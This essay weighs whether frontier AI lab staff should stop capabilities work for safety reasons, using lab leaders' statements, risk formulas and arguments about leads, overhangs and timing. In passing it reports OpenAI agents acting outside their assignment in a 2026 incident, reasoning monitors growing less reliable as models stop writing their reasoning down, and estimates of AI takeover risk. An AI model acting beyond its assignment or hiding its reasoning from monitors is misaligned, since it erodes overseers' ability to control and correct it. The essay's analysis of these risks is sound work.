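# Can employees of frontier AI labs be persuaded to stop capabilities work because it harms safety?

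## What would stopping capabilities work mean?

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some people, including a few who used to do capabilities work, argue that it raises the chance of a catastrophe and that the researchers doing it should stop. By catastrophe they mean human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI.

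Legal definitions of a frontier developer are based on scale. A California law in force since January 2026 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic has proposed legal duties for frontier developers that would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to identify the very large firms.

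### What capabilities staff do all week

Labs build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, and the billions of numbers that make up the model are adjusted slightly to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass certain checks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Capabilities staff try to make each stage produce a more capable model, often by using more computing power or using it more efficiently.

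The daily work is quite technical. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists sample projects that include speeding up a new attention mechanism (the component that relates the words in a passage to one another), comparing how efficiently different versions of the standard model design use computing power, preparing datasets, and spreading one training job across thousands of processors so that it survives when some fail. Few of these projects look dangerous in themselves, and any danger comes from what the finished model can do, months later, after hundreds of people have contributed.

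Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a fuller inventory in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work into more than sixty tasks. One group of tasks involves watching a training run, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. Staff also have a good deal of freedom in choosing which problems to work on. Prakhar Agarwal, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said in remarks reported by NDTV that researchers are expected "to identify a gap and then go solve that problem."

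AI now does part of the job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at public prices. (Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code with some independence.) The research organisation got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours. So if an engineer stops capabilities work in late 2026, the lab probably loses their judgement and direction more than the time they spent writing code.

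### Why the labs' own leaders call the technology dangerous

Some lab leaders have given these warnings too. According to Time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority."

That sentence gave no mechanism, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described one in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Labs grow these systems more than they design them, by repeating a simple optimisation step with vast computing power, and nobody can fully describe how the result works. A lab can train a model to behave well in the situations the lab thought to include, but that behaviour must also carry over to situations it did not include, and more capable models meet more of those. Pachocki's example is a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts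 AI models. OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their assignment and against the spirit of their training.

Some of this would be tolerable if researchers could reliably predict misbehaviour. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. He also expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.

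Anthropic has told prospective shareholders much the same. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its October 2026 filing for a share sale raised the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The filing is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because companies selling shares have to disclose risks and have good reason to disclose too many. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is better evidence, because Anthropic gave up time to do it. Amodei announced on November 30 that pretraining would be delayed by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too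 Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei is not a natural pessimist, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) describes him as no fan of AI "doomerism".

### The blurred line between capabilities and safety

Safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm when they do not. It is hard to distinguish from capabilities work in practice, though easy in theory. The standard example of this difficulty is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

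The method has three steps. People look at pairs of answers from a model and mark which they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, fitted so that the scores predict the choices:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

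Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF in the late 2010s, and several of them had safety in mind. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what people want, so learning it from human judgements looked like a necessary first step towards controlling more powerful systems. RLHF also turned out to be commercially useful. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions, and RLHF helps train it to answer. Pachocki calls the method key to training early AI assistants, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment. People close to the work still disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains, since ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3 and a free, simple chat window.

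Nothing in the formula separates "safer" from "more useful". The score rises with whatever the raters like, and they like both harmless answers and answers that get the job done.

Capabilities work can also help safety. Reading a model's written reasoning is a safety technique that became possible only because capabilities researchers had built models that reason in writing. Pachocki describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general progress. Anthropic's job description for pretraining engineers includes, as a sample project, visualising what goes on inside a model, which could equally be a safety team's project.

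Some work clearly falls on one side of the distinction. Making a training run cheaper is capabilities work, and testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is safety work. But both definitions depend on the work's purpose, not its effect on risk, and people on safety teams can misjudge that effect as easily as anyone else.

### Ways of stopping

"Stop" could mean at least five things for someone in a capabilities job:

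- Leaving the field. The lab loses the person's labour and no other AI developer gains it.
- Moving to safety work, at the same lab or elsewhere. How much this changes depends on the new job, for the reasons just given. An engineer who goes from speeding up training to making a chatbot more helpful has changed teams and perhaps not much else.
- Moving to an outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The skills carry over, and an evaluator does not compete to build the strongest model.
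- Refusing particular projects while staying employed. A researcher might decline to help automate AI research, say, and go on maintaining datasets.
- Making a conditional commitment, a promise to stop that binds only if enough others make the same promise.

Refusal is the easiest of these to begin and perhaps the easiest for a lab to absorb. Figures OpenAI has published on computing power suggest how a lab might do so. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Specialists' time is harder to redirect than processors, but a refused project still frees up resources, and the lab will look for another use for them.

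A conditional promise addresses the problem of acting alone, which companies also face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary, though any single lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. An employee may reason the same way about resigning. Under a conditional promise, each signer keeps working until an agreed number have signed, so nobody gives up a job for nothing, but if the number is never reached, nobody stops. By contrast, Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition with more than 1,200 signatures from lab employees, urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development but contained no promise about the signers' own work.

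Any of the five could be temporary. Someone might stop until a particular safeguard exists or governments have set rules, and then resume capabilities work.

Moving to a rival lab does not count as stopping capabilities work, whatever the reason for the move. Such moves are common enough to matter when counting departures. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, for example, describes a researcher who left OpenAI but stayed in the industry.

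### Worse for safety, or worse overall?

The argument for stopping usually rests on the claim that capabilities work is net-negative for safety, meaning that it raises the chance of catastrophe even after counting its safety benefits. A particular researcher's work is net-negative if catastrophe is more likely when they do the work than when they don't, given how everyone else would actually respond in each case.

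It does not follow that the work is bad overall. Take some invented numbers. Suppose one person's work raises the chance of extinction by one in ten million. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 800 expected deaths. Someone who thought that the same work would bring forward medical discoveries saving 5,000 lives could grant every word of the safety argument and carry on. (Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will put the cost far higher, and for that person the discoveries may not come close.)

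Different arguments therefore answer different charges. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers reach them. That is a claim about p and q, and if it is right, the work may not be net-negative for safety. He also hopes for new therapies and material abundance, but these don't change p or q; they are benefits to weigh against any harm to safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appeal to both kinds of benefit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they set a limit on what they would risk for these benefits. In a line quoted by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they say they would rather never build superintelligence,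 meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender humanity's control over its future.

### Three separate questions

Whether lab employees can be persuaded to stop involves three questions: whether capabilities work at a frontier lab is net-negative for safety, whether the people who do it could come to believe that it is, and whether those who believed it would act on the belief. The answer to the first could be yes even if no employee were ever convinced. The second concerns evidence, argument and the influence of people's surroundings. The third also involves money, loyalty, ambition and whatever else a person would have to give up.

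People can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about what to do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with the warning while still working there. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger spoke of a sincere belief that AI could wipe out humanity, and he put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. His staying is consistent with that view, since his job is safety work and he may well think that it lowers the risk.

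## Does one researcher's capabilities work make catastrophe more likely?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are advancing faster than the means to control them.
2. Extra time before the most dangerous systems arrive would lower the chance of catastrophe, because people would use it to prepare.
3. Each capabilities researcher's work uses up some of that time.
4. Little else in the work makes up for the loss.

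If all four hold, the work is net-negative for safety. Most of them are matters of degree, though, so a person can accept the first three and still think the benefits outweigh the harms.

Some people who advise software engineers against lab jobs argue that a frontier lab's main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that no lab is on track to learn how to control such a system before it is built. They also object to many safety jobs, because they think labs turn whatever safety research they can into better products (RLHF is their usual example) and put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe. They consider even small advances in capabilities irresponsible, since nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it. If an engineer says that someone else would take the job anyway, they reply that this at best makes the engineer's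 contribution to capabilities small, and that the engineer still has to show that the job does some good.

Well-informed people disagree about this. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked 22 people it considered well placed to answer and published the 11 replies it received in *Anonymous advice*. All the replies predate GPT-4. One respondent thought that hastening disaster was the main effect of capabilities work and far outweighed every side benefit. Another thought the effect of one engineer was "usually small" and easy to outweigh. A third listed considerations of similar size on both sides and advised against confidence in any answer. Much of the disagreement is about how large these effects are, so it helps to write down estimates of them.

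### One person's effect as a formula

A simple model of the effect is:

change in risk = (1 − r) × (g·a − h·b)

- r is replaceability, the share of the person's work that would happen anyway if they left.
- g is the number of years by which the work brings the frontier forward.
- a is the risk removed by each extra year of preparation.
- h is the number of years that the work adds to the employer's lead over its rivals.
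- b is the risk removed by each year of that lead.

A positive result means more risk. The product g·a is the harm from using up time, and h·b is the benefit from putting the employer further ahead, if that employer having a lead does any good. Anything the work produces that is directly useful to safety research also reduces the total.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Let r = 0.8, g = 0.0001, a = 0.02 and h = 0.0005. In more familiar units, a year of this person's work brings the frontier forward by 53 minutes and adds about four and a half hours to the employer's lead, and a year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. The harm g·a is then 2 in a million, before allowing for replaceability. The result depends on b:

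| b | h·b | Change in risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 in a million | down 6 in 10 million | about 4,800 fewer |
| 0.004 | 2 in a million | none | none |
| 0.002 | 1 in a million | up 2 in 10 million | about 1,600 more |

So if two researchers disagree only about the value of a year's lead, one could conclude that the job saves thousands of lives and the other that it causes more than a thousand deaths.

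The example favours the employer's case by making h five times as large as g. That is possible if several labs are close together, because work that moves one lab forward by four and a half hours then moves the frontier only when that lab is the one setting it, which here is one time in five. But when a lab is clearly in front, an hour of its progress moves the frontier by an hour and adds at most an hour to its lead. For that lab h can't exceed g, so the work lowers risk only if a year of lead reduces risk by more than a year of everybody's preparation does. If h is cut to 0.0001 and b stays at 0.01, the first row of the table changes from a fall in risk of 6 in 10 million to a rise of 2 in 10 million.

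Leads also shrink as knowledge spreads to rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rival countries in which the follower closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month just by picking up what the leader has learned. At that rate, nearly three quarters of any addition to the lead would be gone within a year. Publishing the work would speed this up.

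### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Replaceability can make one person's effect very small. If r is 0.99 instead of 0.8, the 1,600 expected deaths in the table fall to 80. But r applies to everything inside the brackets, so raising it shrinks the benefits and harms by the same proportion and doesn't change whether the net effect is good or bad. A researcher who says that a replacement would do the same damage should also accept that the replacement would give the employer the same lead.

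The simple formula fails when the replacement affects progress and the lead in different proportions. Suppose the employer fills the vacancy with an equally good researcher from a rival, and the rival can make up only 80 percent of what it has lost. The industry loses the same amount of work as before, but the rival now bears the loss. If the original researcher stays, the rival keeps its full strength, so the employer's lead is smaller than if they left. The brackets now contain g·a + h·b. If b = 0.01 and the rival's shortage slows the frontier as much as the employer's would have, staying raises the risk by 14 in 10 million, whereas the simple formula gave a fall of 6 in 10 million.

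The effect also depends on how skilled the departing researcher and the replacement are. One 80,000 Hours respondent estimated a single person's contribution from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would add one part in 6,000, or about 88 minutes of progress per year, which is not far from the 53 minutes in the example. This average may mislead, because another respondent described an "extreme concentration of talent" in which top researchers and engineers individually account for large amounts of progress. A third imagined a stroke of genius that brings forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by six months, and thought that revealing it to an employer would probably do more harm than good. In that case g is 0.5, five thousand times the figure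 in the example.

Nobody has measured r, g or h for a researcher at a frontier lab. A lab could try to measure them by looking at how projects fared after the people running them left.

### Is control really falling behind?

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from inside the labs. Besides saying that no lab has solved alignment well enough, Pachocki warned in September that the world is unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the same month that the company has no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems, according to the summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Amodei has written that governments' first measures are at least a year out of step with AI progress, and that serious risks from AI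 acting autonomously may not be far off. These are judgments, not measurements, and people who build a technology may overrate its power. Still, all of them would benefit more from saying that control was keeping up with AI progress.

A natural objection is that stronger models follow people's intentions better. They grasp what a person wanted when a weaker model would misunderstand the request, and customers pay for the difference. One 80,000 Hours respondent pointed out that aligning a language model makes it more useful without giving the underlying model a much better understanding of the world. People usually see that better understanding as a key driver of misalignment risk, so capabilities work that makes models more useful by aligning them may well reduce risk.

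The same respondent distinguished it from "AGI-bottleneck" work, meaning work on the obstacles that still stand between current systems and AGI. The largest category was more efficient training of large models that understand the world, through better architectures, optimisers, low-precision arithmetic or hardware. The respondent considered publicly disclosed work of this type "probably net harmful, but not obviously so." Much of what pretraining engineers do fits that description. And a model that grasps intentions better doesn't necessarily act on them outside the situations its developers tested, which was Pachocki's worry about OpenAI's agents. The objection therefore supports teaching a finished model to be helpful more than it supports making the next training run cheaper.

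### How much risk does a year remove?

It seems obvious that more time to prepare would help, but it helps only if people use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The danger in any month is:

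danger = (risk of having the current model in use + risk per unit of new capability × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research adds to knowledge that protects every later model. In the baseline scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8 percent of the danger. Slowing down means that people know more about safety when each new level of capability arrives, and also that the world spends longer with each model along the way.

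If safety research produces no useful knowledge, slowing capability research only adds risk. In Gan's example, a rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a lab's computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. When safety research does nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In the formula for one researcher, *a* would then be negative, so speeding up capability research would make the world safer.

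Few people think safety research is that useless. A much more hopeful figure comes from judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for reducing existential risk by slowing American labs. They put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the improvement as what a 12-month pause would buy, which makes a equal to 0.35. With the other invented inputs unchanged, b would then have to exceed 0.07 before the work lowered risk. (In so dangerous a world, b might be higher too.)

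*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a comparable range for the risk of an AI takeover, from 7 percent if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work to 75 percent if there is almost no dedicated effort. Dividing the difference by ten gives about seven percentage points a year, but this probably overstates the value of time alone, because the better plan also includes far more effort and political will.

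Gan calls the numbers scenario inputs and writes that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." Nobody has measured b either, which depends on what a particular lab would do with its lead. The invented value of a, 0.02, is on the cautious side of the range, and a reader who finds the second premise plausible should probably try larger values.

### Computing power saved up for later

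Another objection is that slowing down can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. If labs stop training models while chip factories keep running, computing power accumulates, and the labs can use it all at once when they resume. AI researchers call this an overhang.

Gan's model shows how much of a delay disappears this way. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a lab that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much, and its research goes twice as fast at the same level of capability. A pause of d months at the start of a period that would otherwise last T months delays the end by:

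delay at the end = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γd) − 1) × e^(−γT)]

Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 a month. When T is 18, a 12-month pause delays the end by 5.2 months. A very short pause delays it by an even smaller share of the pause's length, about 35 percent. If a single researcher's departure works the same way, the 53 minutes in the example shrink to about 19 by the time the most dangerous systems arrive.

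That is a good reason to use a smaller g, but a weak reason to expect a dangerous jump, at least after a resignation. When one person leaves, the lab gives their chips to somebody else rather than leaving them idle, as OpenAI did with most of the capacity it took from its Astra model. The argument about a stockpile is more relevant to industry-wide pauses.

Even there, a pause can lower or raise the chance of catastrophe, depending on when it starts. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, even if safety research yields nothing, because the lab then moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises it. Both results assume that a gain in capability is no more dangerous when it happens twice as fast. People who worry about an overhang tend to doubt this, and if they are right, the early pause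 could also add risk.

One version of the worry does apply to individual researchers. An 80,000 Hours respondent suggested that spending more on large models now leaves less room for spending to surge near the time of AGI, which could give the world longer with systems just short of AGI. The respondent added that the extra spending probably pays for some work on the bottlenecks to AGI.

### Better models as tools for safety research

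Safety researchers need AI systems to study, and they can use capable ones as assistants. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes both benefits in a model of when to launch superintelligence. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners and make moderate progress. Once they have AGI, they can study it directly and use it in their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of the model's scenarios, the best option is to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default and pause before deploying it.

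If that is right, the fourth premise is doubtful, since capabilities work would bring the windfall closer. But a researcher who speeds up the arrival of AGI helps only if the lab then pauses while safety staff study it, and a lab with a rival close behind may not pause.

Some of the work also can't wait for the windfall. Another of the 80,000 Hours respondents suggested a problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. Suppose humanity has five years after the invention of AGI before somebody destroys the world with it. That is enough time to solve half the problem, but the other half would take ten years of work before AGI. Each year that capabilities researchers cut from those ten leaves another twentieth of the problem unsolved.

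This respondent didn't claim that all safety problems are like that. The main question is how much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, however good the tools become, and people in the field are only guessing about that.

### If catastrophe is unlikely

Some capabilities researchers agree that a dangerous superintelligence is worth worrying about but still feel good about their work, because they think catastrophe is very unlikely in the next few decades. They expect AI that could kill everyone to come well after AI that is merely very powerful. They also think that killing everyone is hard, that few people would want to do it, and that many would work to prevent it once the danger became clear.

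If they are right and the danger is a tenth of what the worriers think, a year of preparation removes about a tenth as much risk, and a year of lead presumably does too. If a and b both fall tenfold, the 1,600 expected deaths become 160, but the work still raises the risk. Whether the work raises or lowers risk depends on the ratio of b to a, and general optimism about AI doesn't change that ratio. To argue that the work makes the world safer, an optimist needs a separate argument about leads or safety research.

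Optimism makes more difference to the overall balance, since the medical and economic benefits of AI don't shrink when the danger does.

### The lives that delay would cost

Bostrom has made the most careful case for counting those benefits. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, then beats never launching it, in years of life, if:

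(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97 percent. People who quote this very high figure sometimes forget that it comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it. In Bostrom's analysis, how long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting usually achieves little. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a rate between these extremes. In most cases it is no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

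The same reasoning applies to one researcher. In the invented example, after allowing for replaceability, the researcher's work brings the frontier forward by about ten and a half minutes. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1,240 people die in that time. If superintelligence ended all those deaths on arrival, the work would save about 1,240 lives, against 1,600 expected deaths in the harmful case. Superintelligence wouldn't end them all at once, and it might go wrong, so 1,240 is an upper bound. But the two numbers are close enough for a modest change in the value of a to reverse the comparison.

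One reply is that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom acknowledges this, and building that caution into the model generally makes the optimal delay longer. Another is that the gamble includes billions of people who never agreed to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, responding to Bostrom's paper, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

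The objection that changes this calculation most is that future generations should count too. Bostrom's paper covers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In his 2003 paper, he included them and found that even very long delays could be worth it if they made extinction less likely. If future generations count, saving 1,240 lives sooner matters little compared with the added risk.

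## Is the work justified if it keeps a more careful company ahead?

Someone who counts future generations needs to defend capabilities work differently, by arguing that it makes catastrophe less likely. Worried staff usually say that their employer is more careful than its rivals, so the world is safer if it stays ahead. In the formula for one researcher, they are claiming that b, the risk removed by each year of the employer's lead, is large.

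The argument has four steps:

1. Other companies will go on racing towards superintelligence whatever this company does.
2. The outcome depends on how careful the leading company is.
3. This company is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead.
4. So work that adds to this company's lead lowers the chance of catastrophe.

People who accept all this can still be very worried about AI progress. One Anthropic employee who does capabilities work wrote in 2025 that a worldwide halt to AI progress for a few decades would be much better than the present course. The employee saw the acceleration caused by the work as a downside, but still thought the work was probably good overall because it gives Anthropic in particular more influence.

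LessWrong user RogerDearnaley puts rough numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If things have an 80 percent chance of going right when the careful company moves quickly, and 60 percent when anyone else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

But the fourth step can fail even with these numbers, because the extra competition also leaves less time to prepare. If the careful company's chance of leading rises by ten percentage points, the chance that things go right rises by two. In the invented example, a year of preparation also added two points, so losing a year to competition would cancel the gain. Gan draws on a much more hopeful view of preparation, in which a year adds 35 points. On that view, losing three weeks would be enough to cancel it.

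### Would the race go on anyway?

Holden Karnofsky has defended the first step at length. He cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July of that year, Karnofsky denied that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to go slowly and speeds up only for fear of the others. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks, or don't care. If Anthropic dropped out, they would be delighted. They would have a better chance of winning, and an easier time hiring people who want to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from capabilities work, Karnofsky expects that progress would slow only slightly and that the world would be worse off on balance. (His wife cofounded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large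 financial stake in its success.)

This matters for the ethics as well as the forecast. Karnofsky agrees that racing would be wrong if it were like littering, where things go better when everyone who thinks as you do holds back, but he doesn't believe the other racers think as he does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, makes a similar point in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Some companies say they would race ahead whatever anyone else did, and he argues that setting them a good example doesn't help.

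Carlsmith also thinks the case for building superintelligence depends almost entirely on this step. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, for Anthropic or anyone else, and the only viable justification is that others may build it anyway.

The evidence has shifted since Karnofsky spoke. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Pachocki favoured binding rules that might slow every company, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well each model predicts text. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until late summer, explains that this was a real concession because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance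 that its rivals would publish theirs.

This looks rather like a prisoner's dilemma after all. It doesn't settle the matter, since calling for a slowdown is easy and, as Zarkesh points out, OpenAI may favour a yardstick that suits it. Karnofsky's argument also holds if even one or two well-funded rivals won't stop. But an employee who still relies on his 2025 description of the other companies should check whether it is out of date.

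Critics of Anthropic add that its founders helped start the race they now describe as unavoidable. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately. For GPT-3 he proposed using ten thousand processors at once, when people considered a few dozen a lot.

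GPT-3 then prompted DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta to ask for more. Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT came out, even though Google had invented the transformer, the design all these models are based on. So the race would quite possibly have started years later if a few safety-minded people had declined to scale.

That history is a good reason to be suspicious of people who call something inevitable while helping to make it happen. It is weaker evidence about what would happen now, because few teams were racing in 2019 and one team's restraint might have made a large difference. A person can regret what the founders did and still think that one lab's exit in 2026 would change little, with so many companies and so much money involved.

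### How much difference can a careful leader make?

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

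Carlsmith is much less hopeful. When he joined Anthropic in November 2025, he thought that the kind of technology it builds had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could. It comes down to getting lucky, or using AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to solve the problem, under great time pressure and as their work becomes harder for people to check.

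Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sums up the disagreement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) by saying that Anthropic could probably manage the problems if they mostly call for competence and care, but that the outlook is grim whoever leads if they go well beyond that. One could add that a careless company may also succeed if alignment turns out to be easy. Care makes the most difference when the problem is hard enough to defeat a careless company but not a careful one.

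The length of the lead also matters. Amodei writes in his essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that is three months ahead can slow down for about three months before another company takes the lead. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement.

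Karnofsky's reply, as he told Wiblin, is that once AI systems are roughly as capable as people, even a few months could yield millions of person-years of work on alignment, security and risk assessment. If that is right, a short lead at the right moment could be very valuable. But Carlsmith doubts that people could check this kind of work in time.

In either case, the lead doesn't help until the company uses it to slow down. That worried Zarkesh while he was at Anthropic, because he found that the company set a very high bar for any decision that risked putting it behind.

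### Leading by example

Amodei himself doesn't rest the case on winning. In the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is workable, and rivals copy it because candidates, customers or journalists start asking for it. He says explicitly that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He advises new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested once a few candidates have told them.

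Anthropic's good practices might spread to competitors even if it never finishes first. This argument is better in one respect, since other people can see whether the practices spread. Karnofsky makes a similar case about cheap safety measures that competitors can adopt.

Leading by example is a weaker justification for capabilities staff, however. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic runs two races at once and draws its rivals into both. That is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks, as Mowshowitz does, that Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. Leading by example gives the company a reason to stay close enough to the front that others pay attention, but much less reason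 to extend its lead.

Capabilities staff who appeal to Carlsmith's decision also have to rely more than he does on Anthropic being good for the world. He thinks it probably is, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks that a person could rightly work at a harmful company if their own work there did good. That is a reasonable position for a safety researcher, or for someone who, like him, designs the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. But Carlsmith starts from the assumption that an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. That describes capabilities work closely, so someone who makes pretraining more efficient can't as easily set aside whether the company does more good than harm.

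### Has Anthropic given up any of its lead?

The third step is about conduct, and there is now a fair amount to examine. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who criticises AI companies on safety grounds, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its mission. Amodei replied with a list of his own, and Mowshowitz discusses both.

Amodei's list consists of choices that lost the company money or influence. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular. It delayed the release of a model called Mythos, put very strong safeguards against biological misuse on its models, refused to sell to companies based in China, and clashed with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices led to substantial losses, but notes that in several cases Anthropic was also compelled to act for other reasons.

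Calvin's list includes an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, with Claude leading 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but computing power bought for ordinary business reasons speeds up research just as much.

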